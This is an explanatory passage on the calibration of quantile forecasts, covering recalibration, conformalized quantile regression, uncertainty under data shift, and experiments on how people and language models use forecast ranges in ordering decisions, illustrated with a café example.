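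The newest models sometimes have the same problems. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on three real tasks, including forecasting sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann. Each model saw past sales and past customer counts, and at most 512 past observations, which is fewer than some of them can use. The 80% intervals covered between 66.5% and 83% of outcomes for sales, and between 46% and 71% for electricity load.

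Choi and colleagues then followed the common practice of having each model forecast the customer counts first and giving the model its median forecast as if it were the known future count.

| Model | Forecasting sales directly | Using its median customer forecast | Using 100 sampled customer forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 83.0% | 36.9% | 78.2% |
| t0 | 82.4% | 36.6% | 80.3% |
| TiRex-2 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 77.8% |
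| Chronos-2 | 76.5% | 37.4% | 73.9% |
| CITRAS-FM | 66.5% | 56.5% | 57.1% |

Coverage collapsed because the second forecast left out the uncertainty of the first. If the model receives 500 customers as a known input, it predicts the range of sales for exactly 500 customers, when there might be 400 or 600. Drawing 100 possible customer series, forecasting sales for each and combining the results restored most of the coverage. Coverage collapsed similarly on wind power, even though the single-path method made the point forecasts more accurate, so a team that checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. A café makes the same mistake if it enters tomorrow's forecast temperature as a known input, because its quantiles then leave out the uncertainty of the weather forecast.

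### Relabelling the quantiles

If a model's 0.95 quantile reliably covers only 90% of outcomes, the simplest repair is to call it the 0.9 quantile. This is *recalibration*, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. The main method in the November study, isotonic recalibration, has four steps:

1. Set aside the earliest 20% of the forecasts, together with their outcomes.
2. For each quantile level, count the share of these outcomes at or below the predicted quantile.
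3. Fit a curve that never decreases, linking the stated levels to the observed shares.
4. When a user wants the τ quantile, return the predicted quantile whose observed share is τ.

On daily traffic data from Seattle, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 covered 77% of the later outcomes. Recalibration raised this to 91% by using the model's 0.021 and 0.975 quantiles as the ends of the interval, instead of its 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. This method couldn't widen the 80% interval of a model whose outermost quantiles are 0.1 and 0.9, because there would be no quantiles further out to use.

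On average across the models, recalibration cut the pooled error by 37%, the error grouped by step ahead by 19%, and the error grouped by both step and predicted value by 15%. Nearly all of that 15% reduction came from better average coverage. The extra error that appears only when forecasts are grouped by predicted value hardly changed.

Recalibration would not fix the café's too-extreme forecast, whose 0.8 quantile covers 60% of quiet days and 100% of market days. A single relabelling can raise both predictions or lower both, but the café needs a higher number on quiet days and a lower one on market days. Overall coverage is already 80%, so recalibration would leave the forecast unchanged. The study proves a similar limit for errors that differ between steps ahead. Under any single relabelling, the error by step is at least half the amount that pooling had hidden. Recalibrating the small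 Moirai model on hourly traffic raised that error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

Relabelling the quantiles therefore helps most when a model's errors are large and uniform. It cut the pooled error of Sundial, the original Chronos and TimesFM-2.5 by 51% to 62%, and that of the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models by 9% to 24%. The error measured by step ahead fell in only 62% of the combinations of model and dataset, so a shop should test the relabelled quantiles on later data before using them.

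### Conformalized quantile regression

Recalibration usually helps but guarantees nothing for a limited amount of data. *Conformalized quantile regression* does come with a guarantee. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, describe the procedure, which Romano and colleagues published in 2019. For an 80% interval, it works as follows:

1. Split the past days into a training set and a calibration set.
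2. Train a model for the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles on the training set.
3. For each calibration day, find how far both ends of the predicted interval would have to move outward for the interval just to contain the outcome. The number is negative if the outcome was inside with room to spare.
4. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. Move both ends of every future interval outward by that amount, or inward if it is negative.

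Suppose the café has nine calibration days, and the numbers from the third step are −8, −6, −5, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 9. The intervals contained the outcome on six of the nine days, which suggests that they are too narrow. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth number is 3, so if the model predicts 14 to 34 for tomorrow, the corrected interval is 11 to 37.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Tomorrow will produce a tenth number of the same kind. If tomorrow is like the calibration days, its number is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on. In eight cases out of ten, it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine, and the corrected interval contains the outcome. The argument works for any distribution of demand and any model, though a bad model gets its 80% coverage with wide intervals.

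The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the café might have had, as well as over future days. With a particular set of nine calibration days, the actual coverage typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 99 days, it differs by about 4.

The method improves on the split conformal prediction described earlier, which adds the same margin to a point forecast every day. With this method, the quantile model can already give market days a wider range than quiet ones, and the correction only shifts the ends. The guarantee applies to the interval as a whole, and Meyer and colleagues point out that an interval can have the right coverage while both its ends are too high or both too low. A shop that orders by one quantile should correct that quantile alone, by sorting the differences between demand and the predicted quantile and applying the same rule to them.

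### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

A guarantee of average coverage still allows a quantile to cover too many days of one kind and too few of another. The conformal procedure barely changes the forecast of 60 sandwiches made without the calendar, which still covers 100% of quiet days and 60% of market days. The café would prefer a guarantee for each set of inputs, so that, for example, the 0.8 quantile covers 80% of 31-degree Tuesdays with a street market.

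Azizi and colleagues restate a theorem that any method guaranteeing coverage for every input, from a finite amount of data and without assumptions about the distribution, has to return an interval from minus infinity to infinity. An input such as temperature can take infinitely many values, so tomorrow's exact conditions have probably never occurred. Demand under those conditions could be anything without contradicting past records, so a method that must be right in every case can't exclude any value.

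Any useful guarantee about particular days therefore requires an assumption, usually that similar inputs lead to similar demand. Azizi and colleagues prove that their intervals reach the right coverage for each input as the amount of data grows without limit, provided the underlying models converge to the truth.

If a shop needs coverage on market days and on quiet days, but not at every temperature, it can run the conformal correction separately for each group, using that group's own calibration days. The position in the fourth step can't exceed n, so each group needs at least 4 days for the 0.8 quantile, 9 for the 0.9 quantile and 99 for the 0.99 quantile. With one market a week, a café would need almost two years to collect enough market days for the 0.99 quantile.

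### When the data shift

The guarantee also depends on tomorrow being like the calibration days. Suppose an office opens next door and brings ten more sandwich customers every day. The café's 0.8 quantile of 30, which used to be correct, now covers only 55% of days. The conformal correction doesn't help, because the café calculated it from days before the office opened. The café can update it only by replacing old calibration days with new ones, but using only a few recent days makes the correction less reliable.

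Even without a dramatic change, ordinary drift makes recalibration less effective. In the November study, recalibration cut the pooled error by 37% when it was fitted to the earliest forecasts and applied to later ones, as it would be in practice. When the calibration forecasts came from randomly chosen times, the cut was 67%. An evaluation that mixes past and future at random can therefore make a correction look almost twice as effective as it will be when a shop uses it.

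A shift in the quality of an input is harder to detect than a shift in demand. Choi and colleagues simulated an input that tracked the outcome until the forecast period, then became unrelated to it. Chronos-2's average error was 0.59 when the input stayed reliable, 0.80 when the model didn't use the input at all, and 1.26 when the input failed without warning. Four of the five models also produced narrower intervals with lower coverage than when the input had been unreliable all along. Two conventional statistical models made similar errors, because the change couldn't be detected from the data. The café would have this problem if its weather service switched to a worse forecast without notice.

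The practical defence is to keep counting how often demand is at or below the predicted quantile. At 55% coverage, demand would be at or below the predicted 0.8 quantile on about 11 of the next 20 days instead of 16, a big enough difference for the café to notice within a month. Smaller shifts take longer to detect. At the 0.99 level, demand should exceed the quantile on only about one day in a hundred, so a shop could run out several times as often as it should for months before the count became convincing.

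### Inputs unlike the training data

A quantile model can also fail on a day unlike most of the record, even when the data distribution hasn't shifted. Quantiles describe only aleatoric uncertainty, so the model's range may not widen where the record has few similar days.

The café's median line for iced coffee was 10 + t cups at t degrees, and its 0.9 quantile line was 28 + 0.4 × t. The gap between them is 12 cups at 10 degrees and only 1.2 cups at 28 degrees. It narrows because of the slopes of the two lines, which the café fitted mostly to cooler days, so it isn't evidence that demand is steady on hot days. A conformal correction adds the same number of cups at every temperature, so it can't correct the hot days separately.

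Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz use separate small networks to flag unfamiliar inputs. They suggest setting the warning threshold at a high percentile of the networks' scores on familiar data. A shop could have a person handle any day that scores above the threshold. The score isn't measured in sandwiches, though, so it can't be added to a quantile, and they left combining the two kinds of uncertainty to later work.

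CLEAR is one way to combine them. It trains 100 versions of a model on different random resamples of the data. The versions agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so their spread at a given input measures the epistemic part. Quantile models trained on the forecast's errors measure the aleatoric part. The interval is then

forecast ± (γ₁ × aleatoric spread + γ₂ × epistemic spread)

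with separate spreads above and below the forecast. The method tries more than 4,000 values for the ratio of γ₂ to γ₁. For each one, it uses the conformal step to find the γ₁ that gives the right coverage on held-out days, and it keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss.

Azizi and colleagues compared 95% intervals on 17 public datasets covering subjects such as house prices and power plant output. Intervals based on the disagreement alone were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's on average, and those from conformalized quantile regression were 28.3% wider. Most of the 28.3% gap came from training the quantile models directly on the outcomes, not from leaving out epistemic uncertainty. When Azizi and colleagues trained them on the errors of a good forecast instead, the intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's, though their pinball loss was still 9.4% higher.

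The epistemic part of the uncertainty matters most for unusual inputs, and averages over a dataset mostly hide these cases. In simulations with a target of 90%, quantile models trained on errors covered too few outcomes where data were sparse. Intervals based on disagreement alone were far too wide there and slightly too narrow where data were plentiful. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout.

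A test on house prices in Ames, Iowa, suggests that the weights also depend on the available inputs and the amount of data. With only two of the 80 inputs, most of the price variation looked random, and the epistemic part of the interval was 0.03 times as large as the aleatoric part. With all 80 inputs, it was about 8 times as large. With all 80 inputs but only a fifth of the sales, it was about 250 times as large. The additional inputs explained variation that had looked random, and having fewer sales made it less certain how the inputs relate to price.

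CLEAR is limited by using one pair of weights for the whole dataset. The 100 versions can also make similar predictions that are all wrong, for example if none of them has the street market as an input. In the main experiments, Azizi and colleagues chose the ratio and corrected the coverage on the same held-out data, which weakens the conformal guarantee. They ran a second set of experiments with separate data for the two steps, which leaves fewer days for each.

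Some foundation models may widen their ranges for unfamiliar inputs. Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a retail series with a promotion on every future day, which had never happened in the series' history. The model predicted high sales and a much wider range than usual. This was one example chosen by the developers, so a retailer should test its own unusual cases before relying on the width of the model's ranges.

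## Do people trust a model more, and decide better, when they see a range?

A café owner can ignore a model with accurate quantiles or rely on one with badly wrong quantiles, so counting how many outcomes fall below each predicted quantile can't show how people will respond to a forecast. Researchers test that in experiments, where they measure three things.

*Stated trust* is what people report when a questionnaire asks how reliable or useful a forecast seems. *Advice-following* is how far people move towards the forecast, whatever they say about it. One common measure is the weight of advice:

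weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (forecast − first estimate)

If the owner first guesses 20 sandwiches, sees a forecast of 30 and settles on 26, the weight is (26 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.6. *Decision quality* is how well the resulting order does, which for the café means its expected cost. An owner can praise a forecast and then ignore it, or follow it closely and lose money because it was wrong.

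### What people say about a range

People usually say they like ranges. In *Provider–user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats* (Önkal and Bolger, 2004), 102 business students in Turkey used forecasts in several formats to invest in simulated shares. They rated 95% intervals most useful, at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and point forecasts least useful, at 4.7.

The experiment also varied the quality of the intervals. One group received intervals calculated from the data, a second received intervals half as wide, and a third received intervals 50% wider. If the calculated intervals covered 95% of outcomes, the halved ones would cover only about 67%, assuming a bell curve. The students liked having a range, but the three groups gave their 95% intervals almost identical ratings, between 5.47 and 5.59. Their investments earned 5.7%, 6.3% and 4.9% respectively, and differences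 of that size could easily be due to chance.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013), in *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*, ran two experiments on interval forecasts from forecasting software. Stated trust was higher when the software explained its forecasts, and when it labelled the ends of the interval "best case" and "worst case". Adding a point forecast made no difference. However, "best case" is inaccurate for the top of a 90% interval, which demand should exceed on about one day in twenty.

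Professionals can find ranges harder to use than students do. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested forecasts of staffing needs on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. Each person used a plain forecast, a forecast with a shaded 95% interval, and a third version that added a comparison of last month's forecasts with actual needs. A button next to the chart opened an explanation that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

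The staff were almost always right about which days needed a change to the shift plan, with or without the interval. They did badly at identifying the days with the most and least certain forecasts, averaging 0.38 and 0.31 respectively on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 with the plain forecast to 3.94 with the interval, while their answers to a trust questionnaire did not change significantly. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest change in trust.

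### Whether people follow the forecast

In the largest set of experiments on advice-following, people were more likely to follow advice that included a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants in total. Most participants predicted sports results, such as the total points in an American football game, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

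Each participant made a prediction, then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others saw the same best guess with a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own prediction or the one they had seen.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although not every difference was statistically significant. The result held for ranges of different widths and for different measures of how much people followed the advice. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not seem credible, and that a range gives people a check on their own guess. For example, a café owner who expected to need 60 sandwiches might reconsider on seeing a range of 10 to 40.

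Other ways of drawing the uncertainty can have the opposite effect. Leffrang and Müller, in *Should I Follow this Model?*, asked 79 students in June 2021 to forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. The students then saw a model's forecast and could revise their own. The forecast appeared as a single line, a line with a shaded 95% interval, or an *ensemble plot*, which here showed twenty possible futures as separate lines.

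The students revised their forecasts less than half as much with the ensemble plot as with the single line, and their final forecasts were about 45% further from the model's. The interval made no detectable difference. Leffrang and Müller had expected both displays to make people follow the model more. They suggest that the separate lines made the uncertainty more obvious, and that people rely less on an adviser who seems unsure. They also accept that the students may instead have found twenty lines confusing.

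The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The 2021 experiment was small, and its estimate is compatible with the interval making revisions anywhere from about 40% smaller to twice as large as the single line did, so it could easily have missed a small benefit like those in the larger studies. The students' reward also didn't depend directly on their accuracy, while the sports fans' did. The ensemble result is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a range can persuade people partly because they don't think much about what it implies.

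Leffrang and Müller also describe two earlier studies. In a house-price experiment, McGrath and colleagues found that people moved closer to a model's predictions when they saw its probability distributions. Zhou and colleagues found that confidence intervals raised people's stated trust in models of water-pipe failures when the task was easy and lowered it when the task was mentally demanding. A manager who checks two hundred products before opening time is probably closer to the demanding case.

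### Whether people decide better

Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, ran an experiment similar to the café's problem. Participants chose how much of several products to make for the following week. Each unit they underproduced cost either twice or half as much as each unit they overproduced. They received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval.

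The intervals did not improve the decisions. They also made people respond less to the lopsided costs, although the main reason to give people a range is to let them lean high or low. One likely difficulty is that an interval doesn't show which value in it to choose. The top of a 50% interval is the 0.75 quantile, which is the right order when a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus. The top of a 95% interval is the 0.975 quantile, which is right when a shortage costs 39 times as much. When a shortage costs twice as much, the best order is the 0.67 quantile, which is somewhere inside both intervals.

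Goodwin and colleagues therefore suggested a rule of thumb for using an interval, and found that applying it to 85% intervals would give nearly optimal decisions. The most basic rule of this kind, which makes the reason for that width easiest to see, is to go up the interval by a fraction equal to the critical ratio. If a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the critical ratio is two thirds, so the planner goes two thirds of the way from the bottom to the top. The table applies this rule to demand that follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, for which the best order is 108.6.

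| Interval | Range | Two thirds of the way up | Extra cost compared with the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.5 to 113.5 | 104.5 | 2.2% |
| 85% | 71.2 to 128.8 | 109.6 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60.8 to 139.2 | 113.1 | 2.4% |

The rule also works well for the café's four-to-one cost ratio, where it gives the 0.81 quantile instead of the 0.8. It fails when costs are very lopsided. A grocer with a critical ratio of 0.97 would order the 0.91 quantile and run out about three times as often as intended. Skewed demand also causes errors. The 85% interval for sandwich demand is 10 to 40, so the rule gives an order of 34 for the cheap sandwiches. That costs $23.50 a day, hardly better than the $23.75 for ordering the mean. For the salmon filling, the rule gives an order of 16, which costs $13.00 a day, far less than ordering the mean.

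The table also shows why the experiment was a demanding test for intervals. At a two-to-one cost ratio, someone who ignored the costs and ordered the mean of 100 would pay only 9.7% more than the minimum, so even perfect use of the interval can't save much.

Experiments on weather decisions have had better results. Leffrang and Müller's review describes road maintenance games by Roulston and colleagues and by Joslyn and LeClerc, in which people made better decisions and took fewer risks when temperature forecasts included uncertainty. Players of a farming game by Greis and colleagues did better when weather forecasts came with confidence intervals. Fernandes and colleagues found that displays of uncertainty helped people decide when to leave to catch a bus.

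A plausible reason for the difference is that these decisions depend on whether an outcome will cross a fixed line. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it icy costs $6,000, so salting is worthwhile if the chance of ice is above one in six. With a forecast of 2 degrees Celsius tonight and a 90% interval of 1 to 3 degrees, the chance of ice is well under 1% and the crew can stay at home. If the interval is −2 to 6 degrees, the chance is about 20% and they should go out. People can see at a glance that the second range extends well below zero, but they can't find the 0.67 quantile of demand that way.

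Even in weather decisions, telling people that a forecaster has low confidence can make some of them less cautious. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants saw temperature forecasts with ranges and were then told that the forecaster had low confidence in the forecast. Some became more cautious, but between 32% and 41%, depending on the width of the range, took more risk than when the forecaster's confidence wasn't mentioned. Anyone who wants to show epistemic uncertainty next to a model's quantiles should test the wording first.

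The latest experiment by Leffrang and Müller suggests that people forecast best when they see a moderate amount of detail about uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts* (2025), 239 people saw forecasts as a single line, with a 95% prediction interval, or as an ensemble plot. The paper reports a U-shaped relation between the display of uncertainty and forecasting performance. It recommends interval plots, so the U presumably describes people's errors, which would be lowest with the interval. The study measured how well people forecast, but not their ordering decisions.

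Descriptions of extreme outcomes can do harm. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental…* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave 68 business students 20 weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand and divided 750 units of production capacity among the products. Some also read a short optimistic story and a short pessimistic story about each product's prospects.

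Demand for every product varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast. Students who read the stories missed it by about 24 units on average, students who didn't by 16.9, and a commercial forecasting program by 10.7. The students who read the stories also made worse production decisions. They seem to have believed whichever story fitted the latest figure and discounted the other, so a good week followed by an optimistic story looked to them like the start of a boom.

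The stories didn't make the students expect more variation either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would be within 5% of their forecast, which implies a standard deviation. The true standard deviations were 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others. The implied ones averaged about 5 for both, and 402 of the 408 were too low. Planners therefore need help with the spread at least as much as with the average, which is an argument for quantile forecasts. Telling people to imagine the extremes doesn't help them estimate the spread.

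### The pull towards average demand

People misjudge order quantities even when they know the exact distribution of demand. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000). *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) reproduces its figures. Participants sold an imaginary product called a "wodget" for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

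When a wodget cost 3 francs, the critical ratio was 0.75 and the best order was 225, but participants ordered 177 on average. When a wodget cost 9 francs, the ratio was 0.25 and the best order was 75, but they ordered 134 on average. In both cases the average order was between the best quantity and the average demand of about 150, which researchers call the *pull-to-center effect*.

The effect reduces expected profit by a much larger percentage when margins are thin. Someone who always ordered 177 of the cheap wodgets would expect to earn about 970 francs a round, 5% less than the maximum of 1,017. Someone who always ordered 134 of the expensive ones would expect about 46 francs, 60% less than the maximum of 114.

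The pull is one of the more reliable findings in research on operations. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) combined 24 papers and found it consistently. Several independent research groups later repeated the Schweitzer and Cachon experiment in a large replication project, and their results were also in line with the original.

The original result suggested that people adjust less when margins are thin, since participants then moved only a fifth of the way from the average to the best order, compared with about a third when margins were higher. Zhang and Siemsen found that this asymmetry varied a lot between studies, depending on how likely participants were to lose money, how the experimenters presented the cost of a missed sale, and whether participants had a decision support system. They concluded that the asymmetry comes more from the design of the experiments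 than from human nature.

Fear of losses can't fully explain the pull toward average demand, because the pull also appears in experiments where every possible order makes a profit. A common explanation is that people start from the average and don't adjust far enough. Some also chase recent demand by raising their orders after a shortage and lowering them after a surplus, although in Schweitzer and Cachon's data people left their orders unchanged in most rounds.

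The participants already knew the whole distribution, which is what a perfect quantile model would give them. If someone with that knowledge still orders 134 instead of 75, a better quantile forecast alone is unlikely to correct the order.

Practice helps if people get a lot of it. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* describes laboratory experiments in which people made decisions and saw results almost continuously, which gave them far more experience than in earlier studies. The pull-to-center effect shrank substantially and may have disappeared. The improvement came from repeated feedback on the same order quantity, not from trying many different ones, and some of it carried over to the usual slower experiments.

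A real shop gives much less feedback. The café gets one result a day, and the weather, the season and the prices change in between. The experiments therefore support training people on a fast simulation more than they support waiting for experience to correct their orders.

### Showing a recommended order instead

If the difficult step is turning a distribution and two costs into an order quantity, a program could do it. *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* reports three experiments in which some participants chose a quantity directly, while others gave a point forecast, an estimate of the uncertainty and a target service level.

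Splitting the decision could improve performance, but only under some conditions. When the critical ratio was below 50%, people tended to set their service levels too high. For example, the best order of salmon sandwiches leaves some customers without one on most days, and few owners would choose that as a target. An owner who aimed to satisfy everyone on 80% of days would make 30, at three times the lowest possible cost. When demand was very uncertain, random errors in people's judgments made the split approach less effective.

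Adding a suggested quantity made the split approach better more generally. This is the best evidence here that a suggested quantity helps, and it supplemented people's own estimates. The experiments didn't compare a suggested quantity with a display of a model's quantiles, so it's unclear whether people would do as well with a good chart.

People don't always accept recommendations, though. In a second part of the hospital study, Rollwagen and colleagues gave the staff six suggested changes to a shift plan. They accepted 4.4 on average, and 4.5 when each suggestion came with a short explanation. People who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer. The study didn't measure whether the rejected suggestions were good, and a ward manager may know things about the staff that are missing from the program's data.

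For a café, the experiments support dividing the work between the owner and the software. The owner can estimate what a turned-away customer costs, the model can estimate the spread of demand, and the program can look up the quantile and show it next to the range. The program can also ask for the two costs in dollars instead of a service level, because people tend to set service levels too high when margins are thin.

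### Language models as order-makers

Some companies may be tempted to give the decision to a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of human writing to generate text. In a study reported in December 2025, Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's small model LLaMA-8B on Schweitzer and Cachon's problem. Each game lasted 15 rounds, and the models saw their profit after each round.

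The next table shows the average orders when the models did not have the formula for the best order. Each profit is the expected profit per round from ordering that average every time.

| Who ordered | Order at a cost of 3 francs | Expected profit | Order at a cost of 9 francs | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People (2000) | 177 | 970 | 134 | 46 |
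| GPT-4 | 182 | 979 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −61 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 897 | 158 | −22 |

On the high-margin product, the two OpenAI models ordered about as well as people. On the low-margin product, all three models ordered more than average demand when they should have ordered half of it, and would have lost money. A bias towards average demand alone would not produce orders above the average. In one round, GPT-4o ordered 230 units after high demand, when the best order was 75, and its stated reason was to balance profit against inventory risk. The models also moved their orders towards recent demand far more than people did. After the largest misses, GPT-4o did this 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

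Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, because they persisted when the models had the formula. Their results support this only in part. When the models had the formula and demand was between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best, and GPT-4's were within 13. LLaMA-8B made arithmetic errors and ordered about 1,000 whether the best order was 1,125 or 975. But even with the formula, GPT-4's orders on the original low-margin product drifted further from the best order over the rounds.

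Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of LLaMA and Qwen the tasks from nine published experiments on business operations, including Schweitzer and Cachon's. The models mostly reproduced the average effects, but the spread of their answers often differed from people's. A simulation that used them to predict how a hundred store managers would order could therefore get the range of orders wrong even if the average was right.

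All of these models are old, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, so the results are weak evidence about how current models would order. They are better evidence that a model's general knowledge of business doesn't guarantee a good order, and that it helps to use the formula, which a spreadsheet can apply without any judgment.

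### When less trust is the right result

Many of these studies treat more trust as the goal, but how much people should trust a forecast depends on how good it is. Suppose the café owner's own guesses miss by 6 sandwiches (as a standard deviation), and the model's errors are unrelated to hers. If both are right on average, the best weight on the model is

w = (owner's error)² / ((owner's error)² + (model's error)²)

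If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the owner should give it a weight of 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 12, the owner should give it a weight of 36 / (36 + 144) = 0.2. A chart that persuaded the owner to give both models a weight of 0.6 would look like a success in a study of trust, but it would make the café's forecasts worse in both cases.

Gaertig and Simmons found that the effect of a range on how closely people followed advice did not depend on the quality of the advice. A range can therefore make people follow poor advice more closely too, which is good for advisers but not always for the people they advise.

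In Leffrang and Müller's first experiment, the students who ignored the model were usually making a mistake. The model's median error was 10.9 beds, and the students' was 17.7. But the model was sometimes so far off that its average error, 33.2 beds, was slightly higher than the students' 31.5. The most useful display would make people follow the model on the ordinary series and doubt it on the ones where it failed. A general drop in trust would make them doubt it on the ordinary series too.

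Distrust can also lead people to the wrong correction. In 2013 experiments by Goodwin and colleagues, people who lacked trust in the intervals tended to narrow them, which made them less well calibrated. Doubting a forecast is a reason to allow for more outcomes. If the café owner distrusted the model and narrowed its range of 10 to 40 sandwiches to 15 to 35, the share of past days inside it would fall from 95% to 75%.

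Evidence of past accuracy is a better guide to trust than the look of a range. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, by Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from a source whose earlier forecasts had been accurate. When Rollwagen and colleagues added last month's forecasts and outcomes to the display, staff were better at finding the least certain days. Their confidence also partly recovered, from 3.94 to 4.44, though this could have been chance. Confidence was not significantly related to how many questions staff answered correctly, so the original drop was not in itself a sign of worse decisions.

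Rollwagen and colleagues also cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted how much they relied on a model more appropriately when its uncertainty was shown as a frequency. For the café, that could mean a note beside the 0.8 quantile that demand stayed at or below it on 23 of the last 30 days. A perfect forecast would average 24 days, so the owner would have good reason to doubt the model if the count were 15.
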